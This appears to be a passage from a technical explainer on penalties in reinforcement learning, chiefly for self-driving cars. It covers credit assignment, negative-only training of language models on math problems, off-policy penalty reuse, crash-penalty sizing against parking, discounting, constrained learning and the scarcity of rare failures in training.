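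Chung and colleagues also tried two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, so that even the worse action became more likely whenever the policy chose it. Between 5% and 22% of runs got stuck on the worse action, depending on the learning rate. These experiments used natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps for rarely chosen actions. Ordinary policy gradient also tended to commit to an action early, although they proved a convergence result in its favour for the two-action problem.

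*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) found that, for natural policy gradient, subtracting the average return as a baseline helps mainly by making the updates less aggressive. Researchers had traditionally explained baselines as a way to reduce noise.

### Tracing a crash back to its cause

A crash penalty arrives at the moment of impact, but the car may have made the decision that caused the crash several seconds earlier. The simplest methods scale the update for each decision on a trip by the return that followed it. If a car brakes correctly for a pedestrian and later pulls out in front of a lorry, training therefore discourages both decisions. The penalty's effect on braking averages out over many trips, but this takes many crashes.

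Many methods therefore train a second network, the value network, to estimate V(s), the return that the policy can expect from situation s. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes these as actor–critic methods, in which the policy is the actor and the value network is the critic. If an action takes the car from situation s to situation s′ and earns reward r, its estimated advantage is

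A = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

In this example, a car passes through three situations: waiting at the line, with its nose in the oncoming lane, and directly in front of a lorry. The next step is a collision that earns −10. There is no discounting, all the estimates start at 0, and each visit moves an estimate halfway towards r + V(s′).

After the first crash, only the value network's estimate for the last situation changes, to −5. On the second trip, the car moves from the oncoming lane into that situation, so the estimate for the oncoming lane falls to −2.5. On the third trip, the decision to leave the line receives its first penalty, because it takes the car from a situation estimated at 0 to one estimated at −2.5. The car could still have waited when it made that decision.

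After many more crashes, the estimate for the last situation approaches −10. Any action there then has an advantage close to zero, which is correct if the crash was already unavoidable. The value network can also assign a low value to a situation in a trip without a collision, such as when the car pulls out and the lorry brakes just in time.

The penalty doesn't have to move back one step per trip. A common method adds up the one-step advantages that follow a decision, multiplying each successive one by a further factor of γλ, where λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ at 0, the program relies entirely on the next estimate, while with λ at 1 it uses everything that happened on the rest of the trip. Low values make the updates less noisy but more dependent on the value network's accuracy. If the network hasn't learned that an approaching lorry is dangerous, the program penalises the wrong decision.

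### Language models trained only on their mistakes

In ordinary policy gradient training, successes and failures change the same weights, so it is hard to tell what each contributes. On mathematics problems, a program can check a language model's answers, so researchers can separate the two effects by training the model on only the correct answers or only the wrong ones.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested learning from successes and learning from failures separately in two language models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each model wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 problems, and each answer received a reward of 1 if correct or −1 if wrong. One version of each model learned only from the correct answers and another only from the wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained the models with PPO and GRPO, two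 standard methods that learn from both. PPO uses a value network, while GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group.

They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 shows whether the model can still find a solution when it has many tries, which requires varied answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores on three tests were:

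| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 | AMC23, Pass@1 | AMC23, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100.0% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% | 62.0% | 97.5% |
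| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% | 62.0% | 97.5% |

A model that was never rewarded for correct answers became almost as accurate as the models that learned from both correct and incorrect answers. It also kept its ability to find a solution within 256 attempts, while the model trained only on correct answers lost some of that ability. The MATH figures are the most informative because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7% and 53.3% on it is two problems.

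The gap was wider with Qwen3-4B. This model can reason at length before it answers, but it was trained and tested with that mode switched off. Training on wrong answers raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reached with the mode switched on. Training on correct answers did not improve the model and lowered Pass@k on two of the three tests.

Zhu and colleagues also tracked entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. It fell quickly when the model trained on correct answers and stayed near its original level when the model trained on wrong ones. PPO and GRPO were in between. These results fit the junction example, where rewarding one action lowered the probability of all the alternatives. Their derivation has an extra factor, the probability of the word the model chose, because they take the slope of π instead of log π. This factor affects the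 size of each change but not its direction.

The untrained model could solve 96.9% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, so a correct answer was nearly always available when a penalty suppressed a wrong one. Zhu and colleagues call this refining the model's existing knowledge. Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone, but including correct answers at a tenth of the weight of wrong ones prevented the decline.

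### How far the result holds

In December 2025, Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison with three starting models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. For a model related to Zhu's first, training on either kind of answer alone helped, but less than training on both. For a model that had already learned to reason by copying a stronger one, training on either kind alone made it worse. The third was a general-purpose model. When it was trained only on wrong answers, its reward fluctuated without rising steadily, and it eventually produced garbled text. When it was trained only on correct answers, it learned to guess without working through the problem.

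Tang and colleagues agreed that wrong answers preserve variety, but found that the effect depends on which words are penalized. Penalizing high-probability words more heavily raised entropy, while penalizing low-probability words more heavily lowered it. The squeezing effect predicts the second result.

Training on wrong answers can also be erratic. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) ran the same settings twice, with most of the weight on wrong answers. One run stayed fairly stable, and the other collapsed after about 78 steps.

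Researchers disagree about how much weight to give correct and wrong answers. Tang and colleagues got their best results when correct answers had half the weight of wrong ones, compared with a tenth in the mixture that Zhu and colleagues tested. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, trained a model to answer open-ended medical questions. Each answer received a grade, and those below the group's average counted as negative. A ratio of one to five produced the answers that most closely matched the reference answers in wording and relevance. On a second set of questions, where another language model judged the quality of the reasoning, training on below-average answers alone scored 0.544 and training on above-average answers alone scored 0.783. The best ratio probably depends on the task and on what the developer measures.

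The arithmetic of a single update may not explain a whole training run. In a later study, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues took a fully trained model's answers and calculated whether the positive and negative parts of the update at earlier stages of training would make those answers more likely. When a model trained only on negative examples, the updates consistently made its final answers more likely. In PPO and GRPO, the positive part made them more likely and the negative part made them less likely. Wang and colleagues think the negative part helps keep the model exploring, but their measurements don't show whether the exploration finds better answers.

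By another measure, the negative part has more influence. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compared the directions in which the two parts change the weights and found that the combined update is closer in direction to the negative part. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns where training ends up rather than a single update.

### Repeating penalties on old data

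Penalties are fairly safe when the policy learns from fresh trips. As they make an action less likely, the car takes it less often and so is penalized for it less often. But fresh trips take time to simulate, so many projects use each batch for several updates. A single recorded failure can then lower the action's probability repeatedly.

If the program penalizes the policy in the junction example five times for going, the probability of going falls from 0.15 to below 0.0001. The car would hardly ever go again, so more penalties would achieve nothing useful. The probability of coasting falls from 0.30 to 0.05, and that of braking rises to 0.94. Four of the five penalties fell on an action that was already unlikely, so they mostly moved probability from coasting to braking.

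Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why training on old failures has no natural stopping point. Training on an old success raises log π, which can't go above 0, but training on an old failure lowers log π, which has no lower limit. The program can therefore always improve its objective by lowering log π further. The weights grow more extreme, and eventually the model's output degenerates.

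Parallel training has a similar problem, because some samples come from an older version of the policy. The advantages in a group still sum to zero, but *ASymPO* (2026) shows that the positive and negative parts of the update may no longer balance.

There are several remedies:

- **Drop the failures.** This makes training stable, but it also throws away everything that the failures could teach. A milder version in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) randomly drops failures from any group in which they outnumber the successes.
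- **Reduce the weight of outdated failures.** The program multiplies each update by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the car took it, with an upper limit of 1. Once the first penalty has cut going from 0.15 to 0.05, the second counts for only about a third as much.
- **Stop after a set change.** PPO ignores a penalty once the action's probability has fallen by a chosen fraction, often 20%. Going would fall from 0.15 to about 0.12 and then stay there until new trips arrived.
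- **Keep the policy close to an earlier version.** An extra term in the objective penalises large differences between the two. This slows learning and adds another setting to tune.
- **Lower the baseline.** On old data, the baseline no longer cancels out of the average update. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that lowering it has the same effect as adding some imitation of the recorded actions, which keeps the policy near situations that the data covers.

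Le Roux and colleagues combined two of these ideas. Their method gives old successes full weight and reduces the weight of failures as they become less likely. They tested it on school math problems with an eight-billion-parameter language model. As the data became more outdated, plain policy gradient got much worse and PPO stopped improving, while their method kept improving.

The remedies also have side effects. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* found that reusing data with a PPO-style limit produced an update similar in size to one from fresh data, but about 47 degrees away in direction. The limit had removed some updates and kept others.

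*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with tasks in which a program can reliably detect failure but not success. Driving is partly like this, since a collision is clear evidence of bad driving but a trip without one may still have been reckless. The method trains only on detected failures, and each penalty fades once the failure is less likely than under a reference model. In its standard form, the method also ignores any group of attempts that all failed, because the policy has then shown no acceptable alternative that the penalty could make more likely.

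### Why driving is different

A car has only one attempt at each turn, so Pass@1 is the relevant measure. By that measure, the model trained on wrong answers was slightly behind PPO and GRPO on MATH. Variety still matters during training, because a policy that always does the same thing can't find anything better, but on the road a rare unusual action may cause a crash.

All wrong answers counted as equally bad in the mathematics experiments, so the experiments help explain what any negative signal does to a policy but can't show how much worse a crash should score than a timeout. Failures were also common. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got more than a third of the MATH test problems wrong before training, while a competent driving policy may complete thousands of turns between crashes.

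Many driving policies draw a steering angle from a bell curve with mean m and width σ instead of choosing from a list of actions. If the car tries angle a, the slope of log π with respect to m is (a − m)/σ², so a penalty moves the mean away from a. If a car steers two degrees to the right of its mean and hits something, the update shifts the mean to the left, whether or not the road there is clear. The update doesn't pass probability to an alternative that the policy already favoured, as it would if the policy chose from a list.

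Old failures are also more dangerous in this setting because each repeated penalty moves the mean further from the recorded angle, which makes the next change larger. If each penalty increases the distance by 10%, seven nearly double it and 25 multiply it by more than ten. Reducing the weight of outdated failures prevents this, because the probability of the recorded angle falls much faster than the distance grows.

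## Choosing what to penalise and how heavily

Training adjusts the model's weights according to the designer's scores, so a badly chosen penalty can produce dangerous driving even when the training works perfectly. The designer has to decide which events to penalise, how the penalty depends on the circumstances, and how large it should be compared with the reward for reaching the destination.

### Which events count

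Most designs penalise collisions, many also penalise leaving the road, and some cover far more. In CARLA, Jaeger and colleagues end the trip if the car hits anything, leaves the drivable area, runs a red light, passes a stop sign without first stopping, strays more than 30 metres from the route, or stands still for more than 90 seconds. The last rule means that excessive caution also counts as a failure.

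Training gives a policy no direct incentive to avoid an event that carries no penalty. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated drivers on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common there, so the researchers set no penalty for driving past either. In CARLA, where cars must stop at stop signs, the trained cars often drove through. The researchers watched recordings of 117 of these violations. In 62%, the car had nobody to give way to. In 24%, it gave way but stopped before or after the sign, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The cars had mostly learned to give way without a stop-sign penalty, but nothing in training penalised them for driving through an empty junction.

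The exact definition of a penalised event also matters. Sisask and colleagues penalised a car for touching the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the light turns red after the car has crossed the line but before it has fully entered the junction. This mismatch explained about 84% of the 110 red-light violations they examined. In the other 16%, the car avoided the line by driving round it in the oncoming lane. *Argus* (2026), another system trained by self-play, penalises running a stop sign in the same way as running a red light.

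Harsh braking is harder to judge because it is sometimes the right thing to do. Knox and colleagues recommend scoring outcomes, such as a collision or an uncomfortable passenger, rather than the behaviour the designer expects to produce them. Of the 19 publications they reviewed, 13 broke this rule. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

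Adding terms to the reward does not necessarily make a policy more robust. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compared a reward covering only goals, collisions and road departures with one that also covered comfort and lane position. Both resulting policies caused few collisions when driving among copies of themselves, but did worse in traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a distance from the car ahead.

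Designers also disagree about whether a car should lose reward when somebody else causes the crash. Penalising every collision sometimes discourages good decisions, because a car that stops correctly at a red light may still be hit from behind. But a car that loses nothing when others are at fault has no reason to drive defensively. In nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, Jaeger and colleagues ignore a collision if their own car is stationary, since the recorded vehicles may drive into it. This rule is easy to program, but a car that pulled out and stopped in front of a lorry would also avoid the penalty.

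In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) wanted a driving policy that stays safe even when other people don't cooperate. In their simulator, Gigaflow, they had up to 5% of the cars occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply at random, so the rest had to learn to avoid them. The researchers considered fault when they assessed the finished policy. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 test scenarios based on Waymo's recordings, and they judged that five of the collisions were avoidable and the policy's fault.

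### Penalties that depend on speed or distance

The simplest penalty is a fixed amount for any collision, like the 10 points that Isele and colleagues deducted. It penalises a scrape at walking pace as heavily as a crash at full speed, so once a collision is unavoidable, braking does not reduce the penalty.

A penalty that grows with speed makes a fast crash count for more than a slow one. Sisask and colleagues deduct C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the car's speed in metres per second. With C at 1, the penalty for a collision is 1.1 at 1 metre per second and 2 at 10, so it less than doubles. LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, uses a much steeper formula, 1,000(v² + 0.5), which gives 1,500 and 100,500 at those speeds, a 67-fold increase. Because v is squared, the penalty grows roughly in line with the energy of the impact.

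Both penalties arrive only on contact. Lu and colleagues start theirs a metre earlier. At each step, their policy (called BC-SAC) receives the sum of two rewards, neither of which can rise above zero:

R_collision = min(d − 1, 0)

R_off-road = clip(−1 − e, −2, 0)

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and e is the distance in metres past the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. The "clip" function keeps the result between −2 and 0. A car two metres from the nearest vehicle loses nothing, but it loses 0.6 per step at 40 centimetres and 1 on contact. It also loses nothing when it is at least a metre inside the road edge, 1 at the edge, and 2 when it is a metre or more beyond.

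Cars pass close to things much more often than they hit them, so this design gives the policy far more to learn from. Every extra centimetre of clearance also raises the reward, so the policy can learn which way to move. But driving close to things is often harmless, and this design penalises it anyway. If the program applied the reward 15 times a second, the rate of Waymo's recordings, driving half a metre from a row of parked cars for two seconds would incur a 15-point penalty, the same as touching one of them for a full second.

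Neither formula rewards progress, so a car parked well away from everything gets the highest possible reward. Lu and colleagues get the car to move by adding behaviour cloning to the objective:

expected return + λ × average of log π(human action).

The second term teaches normal driving, which leaves the reward to mark danger. The weight λ decides how much one counts against the other.

Designers can also warn a car of danger early without changing which policy scores highest. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how in 1999. The designer chooses a function Φ(s) that is lower in more dangerous situations, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the car moves from situation s to s′. Approaching a hazard then lowers the reward, and moving away restores it. Over a whole trip, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(start) if Φ is zero at the end. This total is the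 same for every policy that begins in the same place, so their ranking doesn't change. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely added hints of this general kind, but none discussed a guarantee like this one.

### Penalties that multiply the reward

Adding many separate penalties makes it hard to tell how they trade off against each other. Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, trained a driving model that combines vision and language with a reward that mostly multiplies instead:

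r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − P.

RC is the share of the route that the car covered in this step. Each soft penalty p is a factor between 0 and 1 that stays at 1 while the car obeys the rule. The hard penalty P applies to events such as collisions and running red lights, which also end the trip.

They took this reward from Jaeger and colleagues, who used these soft penalties in CARLA:

| Behaviour | Factor |
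|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or the wrong side of the road | 0 |
| Driving off-centre in the lane | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Being on course for a collision within one second | 0.5 |
| Breaking comfort limits on acceleration, jerk or turning | Falls from 1 to 0.5 as the car breaks more of the six limits |

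A car that covers 0.1% of the route while driving 4 km/h too fast earns 0.05 points instead of 0.1. If it is also on course for a collision, it earns 0.025.

Soft penalties can reduce the reward for progress to zero but not below it, so clumsy driving never scores worse than standing still. This suits an untrained policy, as long as it can avoid the factors that drop to zero. The comfort factor has a minimum of 0.5 because an untrained policy always drives roughly and would otherwise earn nothing.

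A near miss can still be penalised more heavily than a crash. The factors for comfort and imminent collisions last for 500 steps, or 50 seconds. At the policy's average speed of 16.4 km/h, the car loses about 11 points for a single near miss early on a one-kilometre route. It loses about 2 points for a crash in the last 1% of the route, from the remaining progress and the explicit penalty of 1.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses another alternative to ending the trip. A car that crashes, leaves the road or runs a red light stops where it is, and the other cars have to get round it.

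### How many good trips pay for a crash

Suppose a finished trip earns 1, staying parked earns 0, and a crash halfway earns −C. A policy that finishes with probability p and otherwise crashes has an average score of p − (1 − p)C. This equals the score for staying parked when

p / (1 − p) = C,

which means C successful trips for every crash. This is the indifference point. A policy that crashes more often than this scores worse than a parked car, and one that crashes less often scores better.

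The crashed trip covers half the distance, so driving and parking score equally when the car drives C + 0.5 trip lengths per crash, where C is the crash penalty. On 10-kilometre trips with C at 10, that is one crash every 105 kilometres. For the two to score equally at one crash per million kilometres, C must be almost exactly 100,000.

The indifference point does not predict how often a trained car will crash, because fewer crashes always mean a higher score. But C also determines how much extra crash risk is worth accepting in every smaller decision. A manoeuvre that adds one percentage point to the chance of arriving is worth up to 0.1 percentage points of extra crash risk when C is 10, and hardly any when C is 100,000.

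For a reward function with other numbers, the tie comes at

(score for parking − score for crashing) / (score for finishing − score for parking)

successful trips per crash. Knox and colleagues applied this test to the same nine reward functions in which they had compared crashing with staying parked. They had written to the papers' authors for missing details, and left out a tenth paper because a collision appeared to be impossible in its task. They ignored discounting and assumed that the car drove well until it crashed.

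| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, first CARLA study | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Town driving, after imitation | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Motorway overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Town driving, with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town driving, with traffic lights | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
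| Junction crossing (Isele and colleagues) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

In the first seven rows, a trip that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked, usually because the car is rewarded for speed or progress at every step but penalised for a crash only once. In the fourth row, the car loses 100 points for hitting a vehicle and regains them in less than 0.2 seconds at 60 km/h. Knox and colleagues say that nobody should judge the racing game by real-world safety.

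The last two rows put the three outcomes in the right order, but not by enough. Driving and parking tie at one crash every 0.11 kilometres for the junction and every 1.02 kilometres for the crowd. Even at the second, stricter figure, the car would crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17. (They print −515.71 for LeTS-Drive's crash, but this seems to be a slip: their own formula gives −2,342, and so does working back from the 1.02 kilometres.)

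Comparing by distance is harsh on both designs, because their trips were only about 20 and 40 metres long and took place where crashes are most likely. But their penalties are still too light when compared by trip. The break-even point is about five successful crossings per crash for the junction and 25 for the crowd, and no city would allow a car that crashed at every 25th junction.

Knox and colleagues suggest setting the penalty in money, which would at least give a reason for its size. They note that the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a 10-kilometre trip is worth $10, a fatal crash would cancel out the value of 1.16 million trips, or 11.6 million kilometres. American drivers cover more than ten times that distance per road death, so even this penalty would not by itself require a car to drive as safely as they do.

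### Starting with a small penalty

The obvious objection to a C of 100,000 is that a policy early in training would learn not to drive at all. A policy that finishes 99.99% of its trips would still average about −9, while a parked car gets 0. Training would therefore favour staying parked, which gives the policy no more driving experience to learn from. Jaeger and colleagues keep their explicit crash penalty at 1 for this reason.

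Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can choose the final penalty for a crash, start training with a much lower one and raise it as the policy improves. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten scores better than a parked car as long as the penalty C is below 9. By the time it crashes on one trip in 1,000, C can be almost 999. Training ends with the full penalty, so the lower penalties earlier on do not change which policy ranks highest. It also helps to start from a policy that can already drive, such as one trained by imitation.

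This is a good answer in principle, but Knox and colleagues left an experimental demonstration of it to future work. All eight research teams that described their design process to them had instead adjusted the reward until the car drove acceptably. A penalty chosen this way may suit only the algorithm and length of training that the team used.

Another solution is to train with many penalties at once. Sisask and colleagues give each simulated driver its own C, drawn at random between 0 and 1, which the network receives as an input. Some drivers avoid collisions above all else and others largely ignore them, which also makes the traffic more varied. For testing, the researchers set the penalties to their highest training values. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues randomise their penalties in a similar way. The method lets a team choose the level of caution after training, but only within the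 range the policy was trained on.

### Do newer reward functions pass?

The same test applies to reward functions from 2022 onwards. The scores below leave out discounting and minor terms. Those for Sisask and colleagues assume the highest penalty, a route of eight waypoints worth 0.25 each, and a crash at 10 metres per second.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Finished | Successful trips per crash at the tie |
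|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues, in CARLA | 49 | 0 | 100 | No tie, since crashing beats parking |
| Jaeger and colleagues, in nuPlan | 49.6 | 60 | 100 | 0.26 |
| Sisask and colleagues | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Lu and colleagues, without imitation | Below 0 | 0 | 0 at best | No tie, since driving never beats parking |

The CARLA version fails as most of the older designs did. The nuPlan version passes the first part of the test because 60 of its 100 points come from surviving the full 15 seconds, which a parked car also does. But a policy that crashed almost four times for every trip it finished would still score the same as a parked car. The reward of Sisask and colleagues also puts the outcomes in the right order, but a policy that crashed about once every 400 metres would score the same as a parked car. CLEAR's reward ranks a crash halfway along the route below parking only if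 P is more than half the reward for a complete route.

The last row has no indifference point because its reward alone never favours driving. The trade-off between progress and safety therefore depends on the weight given to imitation and can't be worked out from the reward formulas.

The newer designs are still very far from human standards of safety by this test. How much that matters depends on what the reward is for. Knox and colleagues treat it as a statement of what the car should achieve, which ought to be right in itself. Jaeger and colleagues designed theirs so that the best possible policy would also get the best possible score on the benchmark. A car that finishes every route without a violation gets full marks on the benchmark, whether or not the reward passes this test.

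Training with the CARLA reward can encourage a car to risk a crash when a perfect drive isn't possible. A car that gets stuck halfway ends up with 50 points, and one that crashes there ends up with 49. If waiting longer would never get the car moving, pulling out has the higher average score even with a 97% chance of a crash. A developer can still reject a policy that takes such risks.

### Discounting makes distant crashes cheap

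All these calculations leave out the discount factor, which can make a carefully chosen penalty too small. With a discount factor of 0.92 per step, the penalty for a crash 25 steps ahead counts for only 12% of its full value. A penalty of 100,000 is reduced to about 12,000, while anything the car gains by setting off now counts in full.

The length of a time step matters as much as the discount factor. In the papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, a discount factor of 0.99 was standard, but the steps ranged from a thirtieth of a second to two seconds. With that factor, the penalty for a crash five seconds away keeps 22% of its value with the shortest steps, 61% with steps of a tenth of a second and 88% with steps of 0.4 seconds. One system used a factor of 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second, which leaves 0.5%. The penalty then has almost no influence on a decision made five seconds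 before the crash, when the car could most easily have avoided it.

Discounting also discourages waiting. Suppose a car is at a red light and will earn 1 point just beyond it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.3-second step, the point is worth 0.72 after a ten-second wait and 0.13 after a minute. A penalty of 0.5 for running the light therefore deters the car in the first case but not in the second. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to ten seconds in training for this reason. Their cars still waited at the much longer red lights they sometimes met in tests.

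The same effect can encourage a car to take a dangerous gap. Jaeger and colleagues rely on discounting to make their cars hurry, since the reward for a route is the same however long it takes. They use a discount factor of 0.99 per step and ten steps a second, so waiting ten seconds cuts the value of everything that follows by 63%. On a one-kilometre route at the policy's average speed, the discounted value of all the progress ahead is about 4.6 points. If the car can either go at once or wait ten seconds and then go safely, going at once scores higher unless the risk of an immediate crash is above about 52%. Raising the crash penalty from 1 to 100 would lower that threshold to below 3%.

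A discount factor closer to 1 reduces both problems, but it gives more weight to rewards further in the future, which makes the updates noisier and training slower.

### Costs at every step

Penalising every step can make the total penalty lower for ramming an obstacle than for waiting behind it. On a long enough trip, it can also make the total lower for crashing early than for driving perfectly.

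LeTS-Drive deducts 0.1 every tenth of a second and gives nothing for arriving. A typical successful trip takes 30 seconds and scores about −31, so the crash penalty of at least 500 works well. On a ten-minute trip, however, a perfect drive would score below −600, while creeping into a wall during the first second would end the trip with a score of about −500.

A large enough penalty for waiting can cause the same problem within seconds. In the design with a separate motion planner, Knox and colleagues estimate that a parked car loses about 10 points a second. A crash takes away 50 points, so a car held up for more than about five seconds would lose less by crashing.

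The crash penalty should at least exceed the total deductions on the longest trip the car might make, or the car could lose fewer points by crashing early than by finishing the trip. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduce this problem by switching off the deduction whenever the car is stationary, which makes their cars more likely to wait at lights and junctions.

### Setting a limit on crashes instead

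People can more easily judge how many crashes per million kilometres are acceptable than whether the penalty for a crash should be 1,000 points or 100,000. Constrained reinforcement learning lets designers set a limit d on the crash rate q, then searches for the highest-scoring policy that stays within it.

The usual method still penalises crashes, but the training program adjusts the size of the penalty, called the multiplier and written λ. Each round has four steps:

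1. The policy drives a batch of trips, and the program records rewards and crashes separately.
2. The program estimates the crash rate q from the batch.
3. It trains the policy on the ordinary reward minus λ for each crash.
4. It changes the multiplier to max(0, λ + η(q − d)), where η sets how fast the multiplier moves.

The penalty weight λ rises when the car crashes more often than the limit allows and falls when it crashes less often. This also partly solves the beginner's problem, since λ can start at zero and grow while the policy learns.

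In the earlier junction example, the bold policy arrives 99% of the time and crashes 1% of the time, while the cautious policy arrives 80% of the time and crashes 0.05% of the time. The limit is again one crash in 1,000 turns, arriving earns 1, and η is 500. For simplicity, we assume training always switches to whichever policy currently scores higher. The two scores are equal when λ is 20.

When λ is 0, the bold policy scores higher than the cautious one. It exceeds the limit by 0.009, so λ rises by 4.5 a round and reaches 22.5 after five rounds. The cautious policy then scores higher. It is below the limit by 0.0005, so λ falls by only 0.25 a round. Once λ drops below 20, the bold policy scores higher for one round and λ rises by 4.5 again.

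This cycle settles into a permanent pattern of one bold round for every 18 cautious ones, with an average crash rate of exactly one in 1,000. The limit therefore holds on average, but a developer who stopped training in a bold round would put a policy on the road with ten times the permitted crash rate. Real policies change more gradually, but they also tend to swing between too bold and too timid because λ reacts late. In 2020, Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel reduced these swings by making λ respond to the current crash rate and its recent trend, as well as to the accumulated excess.

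A limit on the average also doesn't control where the crashes happen. A car could meet the limit by driving very safely on empty roads and taking risks at busy junctions, unless the designer sets a separate limit for each. The limit also applies to the simulator's traffic, which may be easier to drive in safely than real traffic.

The hardest part is measuring the crash rate. A policy that crashes once in 1,000 turns on average has a 37% chance of not crashing at all in a batch of 1,000 turns, and an 8% chance of crashing three times or more. The multiplier would change in response to these differences even though they are due to luck. With a limit of one crash per million kilometres and trips of 10 kilometres, a policy at the limit crashes about once in 100,000 trips. Most batches would then contain no crashes, and λ would drift downwards until one happened. A fixed penalty of 100,000 has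 the same problem, because the policy has to learn from crashes that very rarely happen.

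## Finding enough failures to learn from

A policy learns from a crash penalty only when it crashes in training or comes close enough for the value network to predict a crash. An untrained policy crashes constantly, but crashes become rare as it improves, which leaves fewer failures to learn from.

### One accident in 100,000 trips

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) explain why rare accidents are hard to learn from, using the example of a car learning to overtake. A trip without an accident earns between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre goes, and an accident earns −r. If a share p of trips ends in an accident, accidents lower the average return by p × r. When that product is tiny, a reckless policy can score higher than a careful one by overtaking more often. To keep the accident rate to p, the designer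 has to make r much larger than 1/p.

Such a large penalty makes the average return hard to measure. The variance, which is the average squared distance between a trip's return and the mean, is roughly

Var(R) ≈ p × r².

If p is 1 in 100,000 and r is 100,000, the smallest value the argument allows, accidents lower the average return by 1 point. The variance of the returns is about 100,000, so the standard deviation is about 316 points, while the difference between excellent and clumsy driving is 2 points.

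Suppose a policy has one accident per 100,000 trips on average, the penalty for an accident is 100,000, and trips without an accident earn 0.9 on average. The policy's true average reward is then about −0.1. About nine in ten batches of 10,000 trips contain no accident, so they average about 0.9 and give no sign that the policy is dangerous. A batch with one accident averages about −9.1, and the penalty outweighs anything that could be learned from the other 9,999 trips. Measuring the true average to within about 0.1 takes some 10 million trips, including about 100 accidents.

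Subtracting a baseline doesn't help much, because the program has to estimate the baseline from the same rare accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that if the probability of an accident on each trip is p, the program needs about 1/p trips on average to see one, and they wanted p to be around one in a billion. They concluded that fixed rules outside the learned policy should guarantee safety.

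Their argument assumes that danger is as rare in training as on the road, and that the policy learns about accidents only by having them. But developers can make dangerous situations more common in training, and they can have the policy learn from near misses too, using either a penalty that starts before contact or a value network that predicts danger.

### Replaying recorded traffic

Recordings are an easy source of realistic traffic. A simulator turns a recorded scene into moving boxes on a map, lets the policy control one car, and has everyone else move as they did in the recording. The policy can then make mistakes that the human driver never made.

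When a simulator replays recorded traffic, the other road users can't react to what the policy does. If the policy brakes for a pedestrian where the human drove on, the recorded car behind may hit it. A penalty for that crash would discourage braking for pedestrians.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found many such false failures among their policy's 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan test scenarios, which were based on real recordings. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as a road user appearing inside the car. In another four, pedestrians who could not react walked into the car while it was stopped or taking evasive action. Other road users caused the last two by breaking traffic-light rules.

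In the tests based on Waymo's recordings, simulated traffic caused about 104 of the 187 collisions in ways the policy couldn't avoid, such as by swerving into its path. About 78 more collisions were already under way when the scene began. If these had been training scenes, nearly all the penalties would have been for faults in the simulation.
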